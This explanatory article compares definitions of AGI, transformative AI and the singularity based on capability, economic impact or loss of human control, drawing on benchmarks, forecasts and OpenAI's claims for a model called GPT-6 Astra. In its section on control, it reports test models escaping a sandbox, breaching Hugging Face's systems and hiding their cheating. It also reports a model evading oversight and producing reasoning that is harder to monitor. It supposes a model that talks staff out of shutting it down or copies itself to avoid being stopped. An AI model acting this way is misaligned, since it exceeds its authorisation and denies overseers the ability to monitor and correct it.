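# Defining transformative AI, AGI and the singularity by capability, economic impact or loss of human control

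## Background: the terms and the three things a threshold can measure

Artificial general intelligence, transformative AI, superintelligence and the singularity all name a point at which artificial intelligence (AI) would become different in kind from today's software. Forecasters try to date that point, and companies and governments have begun to attach duties and payments to it. The names overlap, and people often confuse them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, lists 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI alone.

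### The four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The word "general" separates it from programs that do only one thing well. A pocket calculator beats any human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models could attempt almost anything but did most of it badly. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that breadth and level of ability are different scales, though many people now say "AGI" when they mean something far above human level. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. Gubrud had in mind systems that could replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation.

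Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and chose it to leave open how the AI would work internally and how closely it would resemble a person. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complains that the term reminds people of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences, so they picture a much smaller change. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and found that they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars.

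The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, calls this by far the highest bar among the common terms, but adds that superintelligence might follow soon after the others if AI systems become good at building better AI systems.

The singularity is the most loosely defined of the four terms. Some writers mean a hypothetical point after which technological change escapes human prediction or control. Others mean that technology or economic output grows ever faster, without bound. These definitions are separate because growth could accelerate on a schedule that everyone had foreseen, and people could lose control of events without any such acceleration.

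### Capability, impact and control

A threshold for transformative AI, AGI or the singularity can measure what an AI system can do, how much it changes the economy, or how much control people have over it.

A capability definition sets the threshold by what a system can do. AGI and superintelligence are usually defined this way. An impact definition sets it by AI's effect on the economy or society, as the original definition of transformative AI does. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* distinguishes the terms in the same way. A control definition sets the threshold at the point where humans can no longer reliably steer or stop AI.

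Control here means people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. Controllability is how reliably they can do this with a given system in given circumstances. Loss of control means they can no longer do this, although writers disagree about how severe the loss has to be and whether it counts if people later regain control.

Suppose a company has trained a model that can do any desk job as well as an experienced professional, for less than the professional's salary. The model runs on computers in a locked building with no connection to the outside. A dozen employees set it problems, read the answers and shred them, and any of these employees can cut the power.

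The company crossed the threshold under a capability definition on the day the model became able to do the work. It has not crossed the threshold under an impact definition, because nobody outside the company has lost a job and no discovery has been shared outside it. Under a control definition, the answer depends on the twelve employees and the power switch. If the switch works and they would use it, people are still in control. If the model has learned how to talk them out of using it, control may already be lost, and this would not show up in the model's test scores or the national accounts. Copying the unchanged model into a data centre that serves a hundred million customers with nobody watching would leave its capabilities the same, but might change the answers under the other two definitions.

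The sealed laboratory is hypothetical but plausible. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from its deployment in widely used products and from the onset of measurable effects on society. They note that a developer could keep an AGI-level system internal for some time for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons. A mild version of this has already occurred. In September 2026, within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI said that the proposed proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra.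 If so, the public could use Astra while OpenAI kept the more capable model internal, although it disclosed some of that model's work.

AI could also meet an impact or loss-of-control threshold without meeting the capability threshold for AGI. Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI include a leap in surveillance, which could reshape politics even if no machine matched people in every area. AISafety.info describes "uncontrollable AI" as AI that can get around any measure people take to correct it or limit its influence, and stresses that such a system need not be AGI. Hacking skill might be enough, if it made the system practically impossible to shut down or remove from the internet.

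In practice the kinds of threshold overlap, as they do in definitions of transformative AI. Karnofsky found the comparison with past revolutions too open to judgment and added a second, more detailed definition. One of its conditions measures capability. It covers AI systems that could do the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of all wages, unaided and at a cost similar to that of human workers. If desk work earns more than half of the world's wages, the sealed model meets this second definition but not the first. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other, but expected that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), however, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found it far from obvious what it would mean for AI that outperforms people in many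 jobs to set off a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

### What people use thresholds for

Forecasters need an event that either happens or does not, and their choice of event greatly changes the date they predict. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two questions for one. Sarma and colleagues also observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Prediction markets must also specify exactly what will settle a bet. These written criteria are usually narrower than the idea behind them and therefore easier to meet, which probably makes the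 markets' dates earlier.

Thresholds also appear in contracts. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft for years contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the changes in wording. OpenAI's charter offered only a broad phrase about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, a weak basis for a contract. Press reports in December 2024 described a more concrete test, under which AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI announced that its revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft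 would continue until the panel had done so. The terms of April 2026 removed the link between the payments and AGI, and the payments now run until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

So no money depended on it when OpenAI's executives suggested in September 2026 that Astra might mark the arrival of AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

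Several AI developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability. These policies mostly name specific dangerous capabilities, for example in cybersecurity or biology, rather than AGI. Sarma and colleagues explain that such capabilities may arrive before AGI, however it is defined.

In a law, the definition determines who has to comply and what an agency may enforce, and a poor choice of words is hard to undo. The Institute for Law & AI also warns that courts in many jurisdictions give a statute's terms their ordinary meaning, so a judge might not read "frontier AI" or "transformative AI" as specialists intended.

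One definition is unlikely to suit all these uses. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, distinguishes four purposes that a definition of AGI might serve. A vague definition is good enough for people who only want a shared vocabulary. Forecasters do better with one tied to a measurable trend. A threshold meant to trigger protective action should be set early, even if that causes some false alarms. False alarms are much harder to accept when the definition is used for a binding public verdict that AGI has arrived, with rights or money depending on it.

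### What makes a threshold usable

The Institute for Law & AI cites legal scholar Jonas Schuett's requirements that legal definitions cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others have added that a developer should be able to tell before releasing a model, and ideally before building it, whether the rule will apply. For thresholds meant to make someone act, four tests cover most of these requirements.

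People have to be able to observe when a threshold is crossed. AGI does poorly on this criterion because no generally accepted empirical test for it exists. The AGI Society noted this after Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had both said that AGI was here without naming a definition or a standard of evidence. Aguilera Briones shows how much the choice of definition matters by checking one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. With evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones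 did the scoring alone, so the details are open to dispute, but the spread of answers does not depend on fine judgments.

The threshold also has to be met early enough for the response to be useful, and how early depends on the response. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should be tied to capabilities, because a dangerous capability can matter before many people have access to it. Labour and education policy can wait until economic effects appear.

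A usable threshold must not cover harmless systems. This requirement conflicts with the need for a threshold to apply early, because a lower threshold covers more ordinary products and gives their makers more reason to fight the rule or look for a way around it.

Finally, someone must have the authority to declare the threshold crossed. In the sealed laboratory, the only people who know what the model can do work for the company that owns it, and they may gain or lose by saying so. Aguilera Briones's concern is that a criterion written by an interested party may be unfit as a public standard, even though the author's interest does not make it false. People would likewise distrust a safety standard that a firm had written for itself. The expert panel in the Microsoft agreement was meant to address this problem, but the parties dropped the AGI condition before the panel had anything to verify.

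### Proxies

When what matters is hard to observe, rule-makers turn to a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for it. The standard example in AI is training compute, the total number of calculations that computers perform in training a model. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, but a developer can count calculations and estimate the total before training begins. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, so the count is informative. Under the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, limits on compute would apply to Microsoft's models if it used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before anyone had declared AGI.

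Sarma and colleagues regard compute as a useful but crude supplement to other measures. The same amount of compute can produce models of quite different ability, developers may design models to stay below a fixed threshold, and outsiders often cannot check the figures. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, because a model below it can then do what once took a model well above it.

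Regulators had this problem in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, and the government had to revise the figure six times within a decade. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the controls became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries and may have harmed the domestic industry. A proxy can also fail by covering too little. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, but used a proxy by banning their placement "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit.

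## The view that the threshold is what a system can do

Most AI developers set the threshold for AGI by what a system can do. The practical argument for this is that a developer can test a system's abilities before releasing it. Fried reports that in 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing, after determining that the model's hacking abilities could reach the level that the company's safety policy calls "critical". OpenAI could not have learned this by measuring Astra's economic effect, because the model had not yet had any.

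Test results also do not depend on how society reacts. Suppose two countries have access to the same model, and one bans it from hospitals and law firms. The economic effects will differ, perhaps for decades, but the model is equally capable in both. A forecaster who uses a capability definition only has to predict what engineers will build, not what regulators will allow or how quickly firms will buy it. Outsiders can also repeat the test if the developer gives them access.

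Supporters of this view disagree about which abilities matter and which people to compare a model with, so the same model can meet one definition but not another.

### Outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system must be better than people at most of this work, not just equal to them, but it can be worse at some jobs. The wording doesn't exclude physical work. Economic value only determines which tasks count, so a system that could do the work would qualify even if nobody used it.

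The definition still depends on society more than it appears to, because of the choice of tasks. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, argues in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that economic value depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If nurses' pay doubled and accountants' pay halved, a system that could do accounts but not nursing would move further from the threshold without changing. Johnson also asks why economic value should define general intelligence.

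"Highly autonomous" means that the system can do the work without someone guiding each step, though people may still be able to interrupt or correct it. A system that stops when its operator tells it to and one that copies itself elsewhere to avoid being stopped would both be AGI under the charter if they did the work well enough. OpenAI also promises to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", where the word "safe" would be redundant if safety were part of the definition.

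Other definitions keep the reference to work but change other parts. Sarma and colleagues use a similar definition but drop "highly autonomous" to emphasise measurable task performance over the independent pursuit of goals. METR sets a higher bar but leaves out physical work. It uses "AGI" to mean AI that can take over nearly all other work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that take months.

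OpenAI's second definition, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work or autonomy. Johnson objects that nobody can measure this until someone specifies which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can independently carry out tasks that take days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each working many times faster than a person. This definition is still based on what the system can do, but it is much closer to superintelligence than to the charter's AGI.

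### Performance, generality and autonomy

A single threshold for AGI doesn't show how much systems improve before or after they reach it. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Fiedel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) therefore proposed a scale. *Levels of AGI* rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it can do.

An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system at least the 90th and a "virtuoso" system at least the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles include only adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

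Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman in 2023, but only at that task. ChatGPT was general but only "emerging" because, as METR explains, it could attempt tasks in many fields but fell below the median skilled person in most of them. Morris and colleagues thought that "competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI. A system reaches that level by matching the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They did not settle which tasks a tester should use, which makes the levels hard to apply.

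"Levels of AGI" argues that a system that has shown it can do the required tasks counts as AGI, whether or not anyone uses it. If a definition required deployment, the paper argues, legal and social obstacles could keep a capable system from counting as AGI, and developers would face new ethical and safety problems in proving that it qualified.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. They separate autonomy from ability because people choose how much autonomy to give a system. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not require it. They compare this to a self-driving car. Even if the car can drive itself anywhere, its owner may want to take the wheel to teach a teenager, to enjoy driving or to get through weather that blocks its sensors.

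The separation also helps in thinking about risk. Morris and colleagues list the loss of human skills among the dangers of using AI as a tool, and misaligned goals and the concentration of power among the dangers of AI that works as an autonomous agent. The same model could be used either way, so a tester who knew only its level of performance could not tell which dangers to prepare for.

The autonomy scale is the closest that any of the main capability definitions comes to including control. It measures how much work people have handed over to a system, but not whether they could take that work back.

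Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who co-wrote the paper, has since popularised the term "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human cognition, including the achievements of exceptional scientists and artists. Minimal AGI is a lower bar than the charter's because it requires only what an ordinary person can do.

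### A profile of ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they apply the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used psychological model that divides human intelligence into broad abilities.

The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each is worth 10% of the total, and a system that matches a well-educated adult on all of them scores 100%.

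GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so someone who had seen only its mathematics would probably have guessed a much higher total. But both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience and remember what they learned.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps. A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a very long transcript of everything that has happened. This looks like memory, but it is slow, takes a lot of computing, and breaks down over weeks of work. They also warn against relying on the total score. A system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia and be unable to do many jobs.

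The equal weights are a convenience, since nobody has shown that speed matters exactly as much as reasoning. A deeper problem is that psychologists identified these abilities by studying which test scores rise and fall together among people. For example, a person with an excellent vocabulary usually has a decent memory for yesterday's conversation. GPT-5's results show that machines do not have to follow that pattern, so a test that samples a person's abilities well may sample a machine's poorly. Still, unlike either of OpenAI's definitions, this one produces a number and shows which abilities are missing.

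### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) to measuring intelligence by skill. With enough training data or hand-written rules, a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task. A chess program, for example, can beat the world champion without being able to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead.

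In simplified form, the formula gives a system credit for each task in proportion to

G / (P + E)

where G is the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task differs from anything the system has already met, P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it needed in order to learn. The system's intelligence is the average of this over many tasks, weighted by how much each skill is worth. A system scores well by mastering something unfamiliar from little prior knowledge and little practice. Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general method can compute, so any practical test has to be a proxy.

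Chollet's proxy was a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects and counting, so stored knowledge helps little. OpenAI's o3 did so well on them in December 2024 that ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (Fortune, 2024).

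ARC Prize has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has more difficult grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the purpose of the series as measuring the gap between current AI and AGI. The organisation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

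Scores rose very fast. Chollet and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on the second test. The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared. The September figures below come from ARC Prize and from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*. The November figures are ARC Prize's, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

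| Test | Early score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted to OpenAI's models | none | 99.9% | 100% |

The two rows for ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The difference is largest at the "low" reasoning effort setting, where Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% in the adapted one.

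Human players remember the reasoning behind their last move, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that setup. No model in these results has done so, and the highest standard score Mowshowitz reports for November, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, is 79%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

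ARC Prize also counted actions, which brings the test closer to Chollet's definition than a plain score would. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

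By this measure, Astra learned the games faster than people did. But the count covers only E in Chollet's formula, the experience gained during the game. It leaves out P, the prior knowledge, and Astra had already been through the largest training run in OpenAI's history. Using simple puzzles limits the advantage of this training, but nobody can say by how much. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

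### What OpenAI claimed for Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a claim about AGI at the press briefing for Astra on 3 September 2026, and accounts differ on how strong it was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cited a Washington Post report that Brockman had told journalists the model qualified as AGI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed a slightly weaker claim to the whole company, that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the claim as a remark that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify.

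Reports of Brockman's remarks differ more in their summaries than in their quotations. Siegler quotes Brockman calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age, Brockman expected that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes Brockman's answer when asked for a personal view: "For me personally, I do think we're there". Brockman left others to decide whether Astra met their own definition.

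Brockman said he personally believed that AGI had arrived and, more tentatively, that Astra was the model people would remember for it. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term".

Brockman does not give a definition in his quoted remarks, and journalists supplied different ones. Constantin paired the claim with "generally smarter than humans", and Franzen paired it with the charter's definition. As evidence, Brockman cited Astra's ability to operate a computer, often at superhuman speed, and its score on ARC-AGI-3.

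That evidence does not show whether Astra meets the charter's definition. OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, which gives partial credit, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of OpenAI's tests of professional work. These are large improvements on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7% and 18.1%. But the scores do not show whether Astra outperforms the people who do such work for a living, let alone whether it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI designed another test, GDPval, for this kind of comparison, with experts judging a model's work against that of professionals in dozens of occupations, but the tables in the launch post give no GDPval score.

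They do include an overall index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If general capability made Astra AGI, Claude Fable 5.1 would seem to have qualified too, since its general score was higher.

The other definitions do not clearly support the claim either. DeepMind's levels would require comparing Astra with skilled adults across most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues would test whether it can store long-term memories. OpenAI's coding software now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work, but by their reasoning this is probably a workaround for missing long-term memory. The organisation behind the ARC tests declined to call Astra AGI on the basis of its results on those tests.

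Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of AGI, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test of AGI as a whole. He also expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson's more basic objection was that without a stable definition, the public evidence could not establish that Astra was AGI. This seems right about the claim as Brockman made it, but it is less convincing as a criticism of capability definitions in general, since Hendrycks and colleagues had published one the year before that anyone could have applied.

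### Whether control is a separate question

None of these definitions requires checking whether people can stop the system. A model would get the same score whether or not the power switch worked, as in the sealed laboratory.

OpenAI's own models show that a system can be capable without being under its developer's control. In July 2026, according to Fried, the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reports that more than a thousand agents took part, looking for answers to an assignment, and that they tried to hide their cheating. This failure of control came before Brockman's claim that AGI had arrived.

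OpenAI then built a test based on the incident, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. The more capable Astra never did. But Astra was better at evading oversight when testers told it to try, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. No capability score could have shown that one aspect of control had improved while another had become worse.

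People who define AGI by capability can accept all of this and still reply that control is a separate question that needs separate safeguards. If the definition included loss of control, the answer to whether AGI can be kept under control would always be no, and a system that did every job in the economy and obeyed every instruction would not count as AGI. Control also depends on where a system runs and who is watching it, so a definition that included it would lose the main advantage of a capability definition, which is that a developer can apply it before deployment. Morris and colleagues use similar reasoning when they keep autonomy on its own scale because it depends on people's choices.

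OpenAI's practice largely follows this reply. It put safeguards on Astra without waiting for anyone to decide whether the model was AGI. Astra refuses advanced hacking tasks. Separate classifiers, which are programs that sort behaviour into permitted and unpermitted, check its reasoning and actions and automatically stop those that look unauthorised. In its 2026 principles, OpenAI also expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to make sure serious alignment and safety problems are sufficiently solved before it goes further.

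The reply is sound as an argument about words. In practice it requires safeguards that keep working as models improve, which makes the two questions hard to separate. OpenAI itself once made this point in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, calling it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately. Its reason was hopeful, that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

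Astra is an example of the connection working in the other direction, with gains in capability weakening a safeguard. OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Both improvements leave less for the classifiers to read. OpenAI adds that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require, so the safeguard has weakened but not failed. A developer who defines AGI by capability can still keep its systems under control, but has to test the safeguards again after every improvement in the model, because the definition doesn't cover whether they still work.

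## The view that the threshold is what AI does to the economy and society

An impact definition is based on what happens in the world and treats an AI system's abilities as one cause among several. Most of those who developed this view were forecasters and grantmakers who wanted to know how large a change to prepare for. They have restated the definition several times since 2016, mostly to make the threshold easier to forecast.

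### From a historical comparison to a number

Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, when Open Philanthropy was deciding which causes to fund. The organisation judged a cause partly by how many people it affected and how deeply. Its work on US policy had looked at changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Karnofsky wanted to consider larger ones. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the standard because they seemed to be the most significant developments in history.

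Karnofsky's more detailed definition has three conditions, any one of which is enough. The condition about jobs and wages measures what AI can do, so an observer could check it as soon as AI met it. The other two depend on how history turns out. One covers AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some new technology, if people later credit that technology with driving a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. The other covers technologies that consist mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if they become the main driver of such a change.

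Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. World output grew by roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 and by roughly 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Cotra therefore defined transformative AI as software that would accelerate growth tenfold again, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

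Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023), measured the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily perform, weighted by economic value. "Readily" meant that organisations would profit from giving the task to AI and could reorganise their work to do so within about a year. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from 20% to 100% on this measure.

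Karnofsky's original definition refers to a change AI brings about. Cotra's refers to the growth that would follow if everyone used AI, and Davidson's measure refers to the work AI could take over. The later versions are easier to forecast but further from actual effects on people.

### What the growth rates mean

If output grows at a constant annual rate g, it doubles in

ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

years. At 3% a year, which is close to the recent rate for the world, this gives about 23 years. At 30% it gives about 2.6.

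| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 101 |
| 1% | 70 | 110 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 134 |
| 19% | 4.0 | 569 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 102,400 |

The difference is larger than "tenfold" suggests, because growth compounds. In the time output takes to double at 3%, it would increase about 470-fold at 30%. A singularity in the economic sense would require doubling times to keep shrinking, whereas at a steady 30% they would stay the same. If the first doubling took eight years and each later one took half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 16 years.

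People had argued about whether takeoff, the transition to very powerful AI, would be slow or fast, without agreeing on what "slow" meant. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used doubling times to define it. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. For example, takeoff is slow if output rises from 100 to 200 between 2030 and 2034 and reaches 400 in 2035. It is fast if output instead grows by 3% a year until 2034 and then doubles in 2035.

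"Slow" is relative here, because a four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained. The test is about whether people would get any warning from the economy. Christiano expected that they would, because before anyone builds AI that can double output in a year, someone will probably have built slightly worse AI that is still useful enough to speed up growth a great deal. The argument is weaker if AI needs one last ability before it becomes very useful, or if developers keep the intermediate systems to themselves.

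Davidson's share of tasks and Cotra's growth rate can also give different answers, as a crude model shows. Suppose that every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, that AI does its share at no cost, and that the workers it replaces move to the remaining tasks. If AI does a share s of the work, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s). Automating 20% of tasks raises output by 25%, which over ten years adds a little over two percentage points to annual growth. Automating 90% raises output tenfold. If that took nine years, growth would average 29% a year and meet Cotra's threshold, but over fifty years it would average less than 5%.

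The last few tasks matter most in this model, since going from 90% to 99% automation raises output by another factor of ten. Davidson's scale leaves out physical work, which also matters. If half of all work were physical and people still did it, automating every cognitive task would only double output, unless AI then designed cheap robots. Real firms can rearrange their work to use more of whatever has become cheap, so the true gains could be larger, and forecasting the share of tasks that AI can do is not enough to predict growth.

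### Why measure impact at all

People care whether they have work, how long they will live and who has power over them. A capability test measures none of these directly, and a system could score very well on such a test without affecting any of them. An impact definition sets the threshold at the changes that give people a reason to care about AI.

This view also doesn't require a machine to resemble a human mind. Karnofsky allowed transformative AI to lack many human abilities. One of his examples is a system that analyses scientific papers, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, speeding up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. Such a system might be unable to recognise a face or follow a spoken conversation. It would do badly on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test, and someone waiting for AGI could overlook it.

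The change might come from many AI systems rather than one. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone consider a large collection of separate AI services that together do most economically relevant work, though none of them is general. Testing each service separately would reveal no AGI, but their combined effect on employment could be the same as an AGI's.

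The evidence for an impact threshold is also largely public, which is an advantage over tests that only a developer can run. Statistical agencies already collect figures on output, wages and life expectancy, and they don't need an AI company's permission.

### Three levels of transformation

By the late 2010s, writers were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. The political scientist Michael Horowitz used it in 2018 for any AI that went beyond a narrow task but fell short of superintelligence, while consulting firms said AI was already transforming business. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone responded by dividing the term into three levels.

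Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI. Narrowly transformative AI could permanently change one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. The middle level, called "transformative AI", could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A widespread rise in productivity would be one sign of it. Radically transformative AI could change the measures of human progress and well-being as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for this highest level, so a forecast of "transformative AI by 2035" could mean a change on the scale of electricity or one on the scale of the industrial revolution, depending on whose definition the forecaster used.

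Society need not pass through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to any broader transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think a sudden technical advance could have radical effects without smaller ones first. In that case there would be little warning. Christiano's test was meant to distinguish this possibility from a slow takeoff.

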